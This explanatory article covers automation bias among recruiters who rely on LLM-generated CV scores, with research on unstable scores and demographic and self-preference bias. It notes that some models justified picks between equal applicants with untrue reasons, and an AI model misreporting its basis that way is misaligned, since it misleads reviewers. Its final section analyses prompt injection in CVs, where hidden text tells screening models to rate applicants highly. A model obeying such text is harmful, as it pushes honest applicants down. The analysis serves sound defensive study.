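# Automation bias in hiring decisions based on LLM-generated CV scores

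## What CV scores are and what automation bias means

Automation bias in hiring is the tendency of recruiters and managers to accept a computer's assessment of an applicant without checking it against the application. That assessment increasingly comes from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns from large amounts of text to write plausible continuations of the text it is given. An employer gives the model a job description and an applicant's CV, and the model returns a CV score, which can be a number, a rank or a recommendation. A reviewer, usually a recruiter or the hiring manager, looks at the scores and decides which applicants to shortlist for an interview or further assessment.

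Employers often rely on a human reviewer to overrule the model when it misjudges a CV. The reviewer can catch these errors only by looking at something other than the score.

### From the CV to the score

Suppose a lorry driver in Lyon applies for a job through a staffing company. The employer may first ask yes/no questions about the right to work or a required qualification. A wrong answer ends the application under a fixed rule, with no judgement involved. *Key findings*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists these "kill questions" among current practices.

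Software extracts the plain text from a CV file, and an LLM sorts it into fields. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, describe such a system at ManpowerGroup, the staffing company where most of them work. The LLM reduces each CV to role, skills, expertise, education and domains, in English. It processes the job description similarly, turning "Conducteur PL" into "heavy goods vehicle driver". The system then compares these summaries rather than the original documents. If the LLM leaves out a driver's licence class, later steps are unlikely to restore it.

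The method of comparing the two texts that takes less computation uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (768 of them in the model that ManpowerGroup's staff tested) that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts that belong together, so "installation of public lighting networks" gets a list similar to that of "street lighting maintenance", although the phrases share only one word. Each list can be treated as an arrow in 768 dimensions, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. The cosine runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and if every arrow has length 1, it equals the sum of products q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₇₆₈d₇₆₈. ManpowerGroup's staff trained their version on pairs of jobs and CVs in which the applicant had progressed, so a high score means, roughly, that the pair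 resembles those earlier pairs. They concede that these records also reflect no-shows and clients' preferences.

Embeddings handle paraphrase well but short exact codes badly. A certificate number such as CACES R489 can settle whether someone suits a regulated job, yet barely change the embedding. The system therefore also runs a keyword search and merges the two rankings by adding 1/(k + rank) from each, where k is commonly 60. A driver ranked 3rd by meaning and 40th by keywords gets 1/63 + 1/100, or about 0.026. A driver ranked 10th on both lists gets a higher score of 2/70, or about 0.029. Yashwant and colleagues call the result the "AI-Match score". Because it depends only on the two ranks, the same CV can get a different score when different people are in the database.

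The other way is to have an LLM read the job description and the CV together and write a judgement. Unlike embeddings, an LLM can at least produce reasons for a ranking. Because it costs more per CV, developers often use it only for the top of the list. In Yu, Chen and colleagues' *ConFit v3* (2026), embeddings pick 20 CVs for each job and an LLM reorders them, so the LLM never assesses a driver whom the embeddings rank 21st. Twenty CVs make a long text, so the LLM ranks a few at a time, working from the bottom of the list and moving the stronger ones up, and then repeats the whole pass.

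Other designs use an LLM from start to finish. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four LLM components: one extracts the CV's contents, one evaluates them, one writes a summary and one formats the score. The evaluator can also use outside material, such as university rankings or the company's own criteria. A survey of Singapore employers found that smaller firms tend to rely on general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot (The Business Times, *Nearly half of employers using AI in HR deploy it for recruitment*, 2026). A chatbot generates a CV score as text, just as it generates the rest of its answer, even when the score looks like a measurement.

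The reviewer sees only a number, a place in a list and perhaps a few lines of summary. The campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Its *Humanless Resources* reports that both showed the algorithm's assessment by default, with little explanation of how it was produced, and that both gave identical CVs different scores.

The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which a high score may lead to an interview, and a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can look at the application. The ICO does not say how often this happens. A ranked list can have the same effect without a formal threshold, because a reviewer who needs a dozen people and reads from the top has little reason to continue after finding them.

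The volume of applications makes it tempting to rely on CV scores. An average opening drew about 242 applications in 2025, nearly three times the 2017 number, according to figures from the hiring-software vendor Greenhouse in IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*. A recruiter at the security company Huntress told the same outlet that she gets between 600 and more than 2,000 per role. Reading 242 CVs at two minutes each would take about eight hours. Greenhouse also surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and reported that five applications in 100 reach an interview, or about 12 out of 242. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications but gives no figure.

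### How common the tools and the reviewers are

Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring differ by a factor of about three, and the high ones mostly come from companies that sell hiring software or help with CVs. A December 2025 survey by SHRM, the American professional body for human resources (HR) staff, found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. (SHRM's *AI in HR* (2025) gave a figure of 43%, but that survey used a different question, so the two do not show a decline.) TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that 79% of recruiters in Greenhouse's autumn 2026 survey used AI in hiring. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* draws on a vendor survey in which 73% of employers used it in hiring decisions. However, the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley, also a commercial source, found that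 55% of UK employers and 36% worldwide used no AI in recruitment, according to TechRadar's *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*.

SHRM's figure is the better guide to employers as a whole, but it probably understates how often applicants encounter AI, because large organisations hire more people and are more likely to use AI in HR. Among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% do so, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. None of these figures measures the use of LLM-generated CV scores specifically, because "AI in hiring" can also mean a tool that books interviews.

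It is even harder to establish how often a person reviews CV scores before applicants are rejected. Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in Hiring in 2025*, a vendor survey of 948 business leaders in October 2024, found that 21% of companies let AI reject applicants without human review at every stage of hiring, 50% let it do so only at the CV stage, and 29% had a person involved in every rejection. In total, 71% let AI reject applicants at the CV stage without human review. The survey is often misquoted as showing that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review, which leaves out those that do so only at the CV stage. The percentages seem to cover only the half of companies that used AI in hiring, so the 71% would be about 36% of all companies.

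Kyra Wilson, who led an experiment on reviewers at the University of Washington, said one survey found that 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools did not reject applicants without human review. That is roughly the complement of the 21%. She did not name the survey, but if it was Resume Builder's, her figure has the same flaw.

Vendor surveys for 2026 contradict one another. In MyPerfectResume's survey, 65% of employers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. In Resume Genius' *Hiring Insights Report*, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review. Wording may explain much of the difference. Another 19% in the Resume Genius survey said that AI screens out some candidates by rules that humans set, which other respondents may describe as automatic rejection.

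The Singapore survey is more useful here because it asked about individual uses of AI. It comes from an employers' federation rather than a software vendor, although on the same day the federation also launched a programme to help companies adopt AI. The 1,000 employers surveyed reported nearly 3,000 uses of AI in HR. In 15% of these, the AI decided without prior human sign-off, mostly in routine work such as CV screening. In 36% it recommended options to a person, and in 35% it made a decision that a person then had to approve, reject or override. The outcome therefore depended on how a person treated the AI's output in about seven uses in ten, though these figures cover all of HR, not only hiring.

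Employers' accounts of how they use CV scores should be treated with some caution. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. Some wrongly believed that their tools only supported a human decision. Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* interprets the findings as pointing to shortlisting in particular. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so its conclusion is a judgement about a small and possibly careful group, since less scrupulous firms were probably less likely to take part.

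### Automation bias and its neighbours

A reviewer with the authority to overrule a score can still add nothing to the decision. Psychologists described this problem long before LLMs. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) trace the idea to studies in aviation and healthcare, where people have worked with automated aids for decades. They quote the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s: automation bias is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's output instead of checking the information themselves.

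One of the two kinds of error that Mosier and colleagues distinguished is the commission error, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on. In hiring, a CV might score 92 out of 100 because it echoes the job advertisement, and the reviewer might offer the applicant an interview even though the CV shows that they lack the required lorry licence.

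An omission error is a failure to notice something because the system did not flag it. Our driver from Lyon holds the licence, the LLM misses the abbreviation for it, and the score comes out at 41. No warning appears, and the reviewer never opens the CV. Commission errors have some chance of coming to light at the interview, whereas an employer seldom learns anything more about the people it passed over. (If software rejects the driver with no reviewer involved, the mistake is simply the system's. Automation bias needs a person who could have looked.)

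The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In older terms, misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is relying on it too little, even where it would improve the result. A recruiter who sees one absurd score and ignores all scores from then on no longer shows automation bias, but may make worse choices than before. A remedy that only makes reviewers distrust the scores can therefore also lead to worse decisions.

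A reviewer can agree with the model often without being biased. Suppose two reviewers each accept 19 recommendations out of 20, but one reads every CV and mostly finds the model right, while the other reads none and overrules one score on a whim. Their acceptance rates are identical, so only their handling of cases where the model is wrong can distinguish them. Leaving some scores unchecked can even be sensible if the employer knows how often the tool errs and has decided to accept that rate. An employer who trusts the tool without knowing its error rate may turn out to be right, but only by luck. Few employers seem to be in a position to know. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said they do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, and in a Greenhouse survey cited by IT Brew, just 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified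 people.

Automation bias is different from bias in the model. A model that scores applicants of one ethnic group lower than equally qualified others is biased whether or not anyone looks at the scores. Automation bias is in the reviewer and concerns every kind of error, including random ones that favour no group. Both can affect the same decision. In the University of Washington experiment, people who chose evenly between white and non-white applicants when working alone followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. A fairer or more accurate model leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to catch, but whether the reviewer catches them is a separate question, and the case for keeping a person in the process depends on the answer.

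## How an untampered CV score can be wrong

A reviewer who reads the CV can catch some wrong scores, such as one from a model that overlooked a lorry licence. But the reviewer can't tell from the CV that the model would have scored it two points higher on another run. Researchers have found four main faults in the scores of ordinary CVs, which contain no hidden text or other tricks: scores change from one run to the next, models fail to pick the better applicant, models give machine-written prose higher marks, and models treat applicants from different groups differently.

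### Identical CVs, different scores

Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria by acting as both employer and applicant (*Technical Annex*, 2026). Staff used free trial accounts to post ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, with descriptions taken from the group's past vacancies. Two staff members then applied, one for each role, with a plain CV of education and work history. Each sent the same CV once to each of the ten listings for their role, and then ten times to a single listing.

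Talenteria scored the legal officer's CV from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 across the ten listings, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Scores also varied when the same CV was sent to one listing repeatedly. Manatal gave 28% to eight of the ten technologist applications, but when the technologist applied with a CV written by ChatGPT, Privacy International recorded both 55% and 78% for identical submissions.

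A spread like this matters most when a cut-off falls inside it. In a second round, the testers told Talenteria to reject scores below 6 and to send scores from 6 to 9 to interview. Two of the ten legal officer applications scored below 6, so the software should have rejected two applicants and advanced eight others with the same CV. Instead, the filter malfunctioned and left those two applications uncategorised, along with one that had scored 7. Every technologist application scored below the cut-off, but the filter rejected only two, both with scores of 2.83, and let through others with the same score. The test shows how a cut-off could turn random variation into a rejection, although the filter put no legal officer applications in the reject folder.

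Privacy International could not look inside either product, but random variation is normal for an LLM. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If a 6 and a 7 are about equally probable for a CV, the model may output either. Developers can switch off the random draw, but small differences in how computers carry out the calculation may still change the score.

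Settings can also change a score. When the testers set Manatal to require one of the six official languages of the United Nations for the legal officer job, the applicant's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. English is one of the six, so the software may have inferred English from the CV itself. The software showed no explanation on screen, and Manatal did not reply to Privacy International.

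In its reply, Talenteria (2026) accepted that there may be "some variability" and pointed out that qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It said the trial had used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation, whereas the product now uses the GPT-5 family and draws more specific criteria from each job description. The published scores therefore come from an older version. Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month, which could also make scores inconsistent, since two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart could be scored by different versions.

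The test used only two people's CVs, with ten runs of each, so it shows that large swings happen but not how common they are. Privacy International did not ask recruiters to score the same CVs twice, so the test cannot show whether people would have been more consistent.

The reviewer sees one score, sometimes given to two decimal places, and a short written assessment whose wording also varied between identical applicants. Reading the CV would give the reviewer a separate opinion to compare with the score, but it would not reveal that the score is unstable. The direct way to find this fault is to score the CV again.

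### Picking the better-qualified applicant

A score that never changes can still rank the wrong applicant first. This is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which of two real applicants is better. Earlier studies compared models with human ratings or past hires, both of which can be wrong. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by building pairs of CVs in which one applicant has all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more.

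The team, from Princeton University, collected 186 job descriptions and split each into required and preferred qualifications. An LLM wrote a base CV with exactly the required ones. The team created weaker applicants by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger ones by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications. An applicant should rank above another if they have all of the other's job-relevant qualifications and at least one more, and the two should tie if they have the same job-relevant qualifications.

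Nine models then compared the pairs, and each could pick one applicant or decline to choose. The main measure, criterion validity, is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the better-qualified applicant. Picking at random would score 50%.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Real CVs, average of one to three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 92% |
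| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 43% |

The ranges reflect whether Claude or Gemini wrote the test CVs. For the last column, the team used anonymised CVs posted on Reddit, and criterion validity fell by an average of nine percentage points across the nine models. Castleman and colleagues consider the results for applicants who differ by one qualification especially important, because they expect many applicants for a competitive job to be about that close.

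The low figures look worse than they are, because 93% of the median model's errors came from declining to choose and only 7% from picking the weaker applicant. Llama 3.3 70B fails often mainly because it rates many unequal pairs as equal. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, however, 65% of errors were wrong picks. Castleman and colleagues favour models that decline when in doubt, since a person can then look at the case. But many hiring products don't have this option. A ranked list has to place one applicant above another, and a reviewer cannot tell whether the model had any basis for the order.

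The team also ran the opposite test, with equally qualified applicants whose CVs differed in wording and in signs of race and gender, so the right answer was to decline to choose. GPT-5 declined in 98% of pairs for software engineering but 84% for a nursing job, while Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, declined in only 37% and 61%. Some models acknowledged that the two applicants had equal qualifications and then justified a choice with something untrue, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs were formatted much the same. A reviewer comparing both CVs could spot that quickly, but one who saw only the explanation would probably find it reasonable.

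These pairs are an easy test because neither applicant is ahead on one requirement and behind on another. They include nothing like the choice between a driver with ten years' experience but no hazardous-goods certificate and a driver with two years' experience and the certificate. However, larger and newer models generally did better, and developers have released stronger ones since. The best results in the table may therefore understate how well the best current models would do, but the worst are a fair warning to an employer that uses an old or small model to save money.

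The main evidence here from real hiring decisions comes from *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of Eightfold, which sells its own CV scoring model, Match Score. They took roughly 10,000 applications from 2023 and 2024 and counted an applicant as successful if the employer took them as far as, for example, an on-site interview, an offer or a job. They then calculated each model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Match Score got 0.85 and the general-purpose LLMs got between 0.74 and 0.77, so the LLMs put about one such pair in four in the wrong order.

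There are reasons to doubt the comparison besides Eightfold's commercial interest. The applications came from the company's own bias audit, so the recruiters may have seen its scores when they decided whom to interview, which would make Match Score look more accurate than it is. The team also gave the LLMs one standard prompt, and a vendor has little reason to look for the prompt that works best for its competitors. An employer's past choice also doesn't prove which applicant was better. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that a general-purpose LLM can rank applicants reliably without help.

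Reading the CV is more likely to reveal this fault than the other three, because the text shows the missing or extra qualification. But the reviewer has to get far enough down the list to open the right CV.

### Higher marks for machine-written text

Many applicants now write their CVs with the same kind of model that employers use to score them. Privacy International's two testers each had ChatGPT write a second CV from their real work history and the full job listing. On both platforms, these CVs scored higher than the ones the testers had written themselves. Talenteria gave the technologist's ChatGPT version 4.4 to 4.57, even though it still had a bracketed placeholder where the degree should have been. The technologist's own version scored 3.3 at best.

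Talenteria denied favouring AI-written CVs and said that a CV closely tailored to a job description contains more matching terms. This explanation is reasonable, and Privacy International also suspects keyword matching. The test cannot separate keyword matching from a preference for AI writing, because ChatGPT had the job listing to copy from, while the testers deliberately kept their own CVs bare.

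In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 CVs written by people before LLMs were widely used. They deleted the short summary at the top of each CV and had an LLM write a new one, of typical human length, from the rest. They then gave the same LLM the original and new summaries in random order and asked which was stronger. They didn't give it a job description or the rest of the CV, so the two texts described the same person and differed only in content and wording.

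Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the probability that the model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the human's. Before any statistical adjustment, it reached 98%. A model may write better summaries, so they adjusted for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV. After that adjustment, the five larger models with the strongest effect still showed a bias of 67% to 82%. (An earlier version of the paper, with somewhat different adjustments, gave 68% to 88%.) A bias of 82%, the result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, means that the model would pick its own text about 91 times in 100 and the human's 9 times. Smaller models showed much less bias, and the smallest, with a billion parameters, showed none.

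How much of this is bias depends on whether the adjustment captures quality. Word counts and similarity scores only crudely measure how convincing a summary is, so the team also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three LLMs tested still chose their own summaries where these people preferred the human's. This supports the claim of bias, but each comparison used 30 pairs and three judges, who were online survey workers rather than recruiters.

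The term "self-preference" is also a slight overstatement. When GPT-4o compared its own summaries with DeepSeek-V3's, it chose DeepSeek-V3's about 70% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was close to neutral between its own summaries and those of the other two models. Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently favoured its own summaries after adjustment, by 12% to 15.5%, which is far less than any large model's bias against human-written ones. Most of the effect therefore seems to be a preference for LLM writing in general. For an applicant, using an LLM at all may matter more than using the same one as the employer.

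Applicants more often ask an LLM to polish a summary than to write it from scratch. When Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLM-polished summaries, the preference was weaker overall but still above 90% for some models.

To estimate the effect on shortlists, the team simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five applicants twice, once with the original summary and once with the LLM's, and had the LLM choose four of the ten CVs. An unbiased choice would average two of each kind. Xu and colleagues report that applicants who used the employer's LLM were "23% to 60% more likely" to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting. However, the chart in the earlier version of the paper plots the percentage of AI-written CVs minus the percentage of human-written ones. If the reported figures are also differences of this kind, 60% means that the AI-written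 versions took an average of 3.2 of the four places, four times as many as the 0.8 for the others. A gap of 23% means about 2.5 places and 1.5.

The simulation assumes that exactly half the applicants use the employer's own model and that everyone competes against a copy of themselves. In a real pool, qualifications differ and can outweigh style, and a model given the job description can also judge CVs against it. The advantage would also shrink if nearly everyone used an LLM, though the few who did not would still be at a disadvantage.

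Simple changes can reduce the preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Letting two very small models vote alongside the large one brought both to 30% or below. The voting result is less impressive than it sounds, because two extra voters choosing at random would also halve the bias. They would also make the choice between a good and a bad applicant more random.

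When a reviewer sees a high score next to a fluent CV, the two seem to confirm each other. Reading the CV would expose an unfilled placeholder in seconds. It would do less to correct for style, because the reviewer may be just as impressed by good prose and can't know how the model would have scored a plainer version. Comparing the work histories without reading the summaries is a better check.

### Differences between groups of applicants

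Researchers have long tested for discrimination by sending out identical CVs under different names. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan applied the idea to language models that retrieve and rank CVs. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among studies in which models often ranked applicants with white-associated names above those with Black-associated names.

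Later results are mixed. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models picked white men least often and tended to favor women and Black applicants. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. For a sales job that required German, the gaps narrowed or reversed. The Princeton team suspects that developers have overcorrected for the earlier bias. According to Anzenberg and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gaebler and colleagues found no significant differences in how GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 assessed CVs that differed only in race or gender.

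A model's size and cost seem to matter here too. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) changed only the identity details in CVs and measured how much each model's acceptance rate shifted. On their fairness scale from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.71, while three small Llama models scored between 0.13 and 0.47.

Removing names does not guarantee equal scores. In the Eightfold study, software masked names and contact details before any model received the CV. The researchers then took the share of each racial group that scored at or above the median and divided the lowest share by the highest. American regulators use 0.8 as a warning level for this ratio. GPT-4o got 0.774, because 59.3% of Native American applicants reached the median compared with 76.6% of Asian applicants. Only one of the nine LLMs, DeepSeek R1, stayed above 0.8. Eightfold's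 own model got 0.957, and the company, as a vendor, has an interest in that contrast. The figures also compare real people whose qualifications may differ between groups, so a low ratio does not prove that a model scored equally qualified applicants differently.

*Bias in the Tails* examines LLM-written CV summaries, which reviewers may read instead of the CV. Nghiem and colleagues built 1,073 artificial CVs from official US descriptions of the work in each occupation, and matched them with real job advertisements. They gave each CV eight names, suggesting a man or a woman who was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Four LLMs then wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job.

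An LLM's output can vary even when the input is the same, so the researchers ran every case twice under the same name and used that variation as a baseline. Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences or on average length and positivity. The fourth sentence did differ, but only in a minority of cases. With the three open models, changing the name produced large shifts in wording more often than rerunning the same name did, while GPT-4o mini stayed close to the baseline.

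In one example, Llama assessed the same CV for a chief executive's job under two names. It credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and cited the CV as evidence of "staff management" under a Black man's name. The first sentence received 0.08 and the second 0.90 on an automated measure of how strongly a text presents someone as taking the initiative. Many recruiters would probably not notice the difference in wording, and the two measurements seem further apart than the meanings.

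To see whether wording could change a decision, the researchers had two LLMs rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. When the LLMs rated the CV directly, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they received only the evaluative sentence, that pattern largely disappeared, but the same applicant's ratings varied more from name to name. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the highest and lowest ratings across the eight names differed by two points or more in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the CV. With Gemma, the figure rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. With the full four-sentence summary, both figures returned to about their CV levels, which suggests that the facts in the summary make ratings more stable. The experiment did not test whether human recruiters react to these phrases as LLMs do.

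A reviewer sees one summary of each applicant, written under one name. By reading the CV, the reviewer can find that the summary undersells the applicant, but cannot tell whether the model would have written a warmer one for someone else. An employer can find a consistent disadvantage only by comparing many applicants, as the four-fifths test does. That test would miss the unstable wording, because the gains and losses cancel out across groups.

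Between 72% and 88% of the CVs whose wording shifted sharply with a change of name also shifted sharply when the model ran again under the same name. Much of what looks like a name effect is thus the instability that Privacy International found, made somewhat worse by the name. As an easier check for unstable cases, Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each CV twice and sending those with large differences to a person. By their figures, this would catch roughly three-quarters of the cases in which the name mattered and require a closer look at about one CV in five.

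## How applicants manipulate the score with hidden text

Some applicants add text to their CVs that software can read but people cannot see. The chief executive of InnoCaption, a Californian captioning company, found about 1,500 characters of such text in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, which relays a Business Insider report. It was an instruction to AI systems to rate the applicant as highly qualified, regardless of the rest of the CV.

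Hiding text in a CV to change its score is a form of prompt injection, security researchers' term for placing text in a document to change what a model reading it does or concludes. The hidden text can be a command to the model, a list of skills, or a job the applicant never held. A reviewer may notice that the visible page does not support the score, but only by reading the CV rather than relying on the score.

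### Why the model reads text that the reviewer cannot see

A CV file usually contains both text and instructions for displaying it. The reviewer sees the displayed page. Screening software often extracts the text without displaying the page, because an LLM needs text as input, so the LLM can receive words that the reviewer cannot see.

If the text extracted from a CV includes a hidden mention of a hazardous-goods certificate, an LLM that sorts CVs into fields can copy the certificate into the applicant's record alongside their real qualifications. In a system like ManpowerGroup's, nobody could tell from that record that the certificate was not visible on the page. Keyword searches are just as easy to mislead, and applicants were hiding keywords in CVs years before employers had LLMs.

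Commands exploit a weakness of LLMs. Most software keeps instructions and data separate, so typing a name into a spreadsheet does not change its formulas. An LLM receives the employer's instructions, the job description and the CV as one long text, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions in ordinary language. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes the most exposed design as one that puts the CV straight after the employer's instructions, with no marker between them. The model can then follow a sentence from the applicant as if the employer had written it. Developers also train models to prioritise the operator's instructions, but this works much better in some models than in others.

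### How many CVs contain hidden text

The best figures come from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. Of these, 83,277 had passed through hireEZ's applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant databases and went back to July 2019. The study's detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%, with similar rates in the two sets (1.19% and 0.91%).

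More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden keywords, experience or credentials but no command. Lists of skills were the most common, and some applicants had copied in the job requirements. Only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400 of all those studied, contained commands. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's press release on the study, describes all the flagged CVs, 1% of the total, as containing hidden instructions, which makes commands sound more than ten times as common as they were.

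If these CVs were spread evenly across openings, the average opening, which gets 242 applications, would receive two or three with hidden text, and only about one opening in six would receive a CV with a hidden command.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a lower bound because the detector must miss some cases. It also flags some CVs wrongly, and correcting for that alone would lower the figure to about 0.9%. When they checked 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as clean, they found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The real figure could therefore be a little below 1% or well above it. The estimate also comes from a single company, which now uses both detectors in its own products and so has some interest in the problem.

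The trend is easy to misread. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, but their detailed results show that the share of CVs with hidden text peaked in 2024 and then fell:

| Period | Employers' databases | hireEZ's matching product |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to end of 2023 | 0.6–0.8% | no data |
| 2024 | about 1.2% | about 1.5% (from July) |
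| Late 2025 | 0.67% | about 1.0% |

The estimated number of such CVs in the matching product kept rising. The team calculated it by multiplying each month's rate by the number of CVs the product received, and the number received grew faster than the rate fell.

Kingery writes that "the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". Zhang and colleagues don't give this figure in their text, and it can only refer to the estimated number of CVs with hidden text. Since the rate fell by about a third over the same months, a sevenfold rise would mean the product was receiving roughly ten times as many CVs by the end. That would reflect hireEZ's growth far more than any change in applicants' behaviour. Neil Gong, one of the researchers, says in the release that he was surprised by "how quickly the tactic is spreading", but by late 2025 the rate in employers' databases had returned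 to its pre-2024 level.

The team suspects that publicity about prompt injection caused the 2024 rise and that fear of being caught caused the fall, but they tested neither idea. Commands made up 4.3% of the flagged CVs in the older set and 9.5% in the newer one, so they may be becoming more common relative to keywords, although the two sets also came from different applicants.

### What hidden text does to a ranking

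Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether the hidden text changed anyone's chances. Baxi, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), using artificial CVs for one IT support job. They had an LLM rank ten CVs, added one sentence to one of them, and had the LLM rank them again. The sentence either praised the applicant or told the model how to rank the applicant, and added no qualification. They ran each test 100 times.

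In one set of tests, all ten applicants had five years' experience, the minimum for the job. In another, five applicants had five years and the other five had ten. The table gives the average number of places the altered CV gained.

| Altered CV | Model | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Weaker applicant in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
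| Weaker applicant in a mixed group | GPT-4o mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Stronger applicant in a mixed group | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Stronger applicant in a mixed group | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A gain of four places is close to the maximum. Ten equal applicants start at an average rank of 5.5, so a CV that always came first would gain 4.5 places. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have put the altered CV at or near the top almost every time.

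The 0.6 for GPT-4o mini is harder to interpret. Baxi and colleagues report that the praise moved the CV up in only 7.4% of rounds, so the CV would have had to rise nearly nine places on average whenever the praise worked. Only a CV that started at or near the bottom could rise that far, so one of the two figures may be wrong.

Baxi and colleagues write that manipulation occasionally lets a weaker applicant outrank a stronger one, but "occasionally" understates how often this happened with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the command. A weaker applicant in the mixed group has only four equals to overtake, so at least 2.5 of the 6.5 places gained must have come from passing applicants with twice the experience.

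The advantage disappears when many applicants try the same thing. If *k* of ten equal applicants add the sentence and the model puts all of them first, they gain an average of (10 − *k*)/2 places. That is 4.5 places for one applicant, 2.5 for five and none for ten. Baxi and colleagues found a decline like this, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly any altered CV rose once about eight of the ten contained the sentence. This gives employers little protection while only about one real CV in a hundred contains hidden text, because a lone manipulator gains the most. Each place gained pushes an honest applicant down the list, perhaps past the point where the reviewer stops reading.

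These results cover one job and CVs that shared a template, and both models are well behind the best current ones. No human reviewer took part, so the experiment measures a change in ranking, not in who gets an interview. The more reviewers rely on the scores, the more of that change will reach the shortlist. The team gave the models plain text, so they did not test whether an employer's software would extract hidden words from a file.

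*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and tested a wider range of models. The models rated 150 applicant-job pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match, before and after the researchers added one of four kinds of text. Hidden keywords were the least effective. In ten of the twelve model set-ups, they raised the rating in 7% to 23% of cases, while false statements about the job's requirements raised it in 33% to 98%. Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance, because any rise counted as a success and the same CV can get a different rating on a second run.

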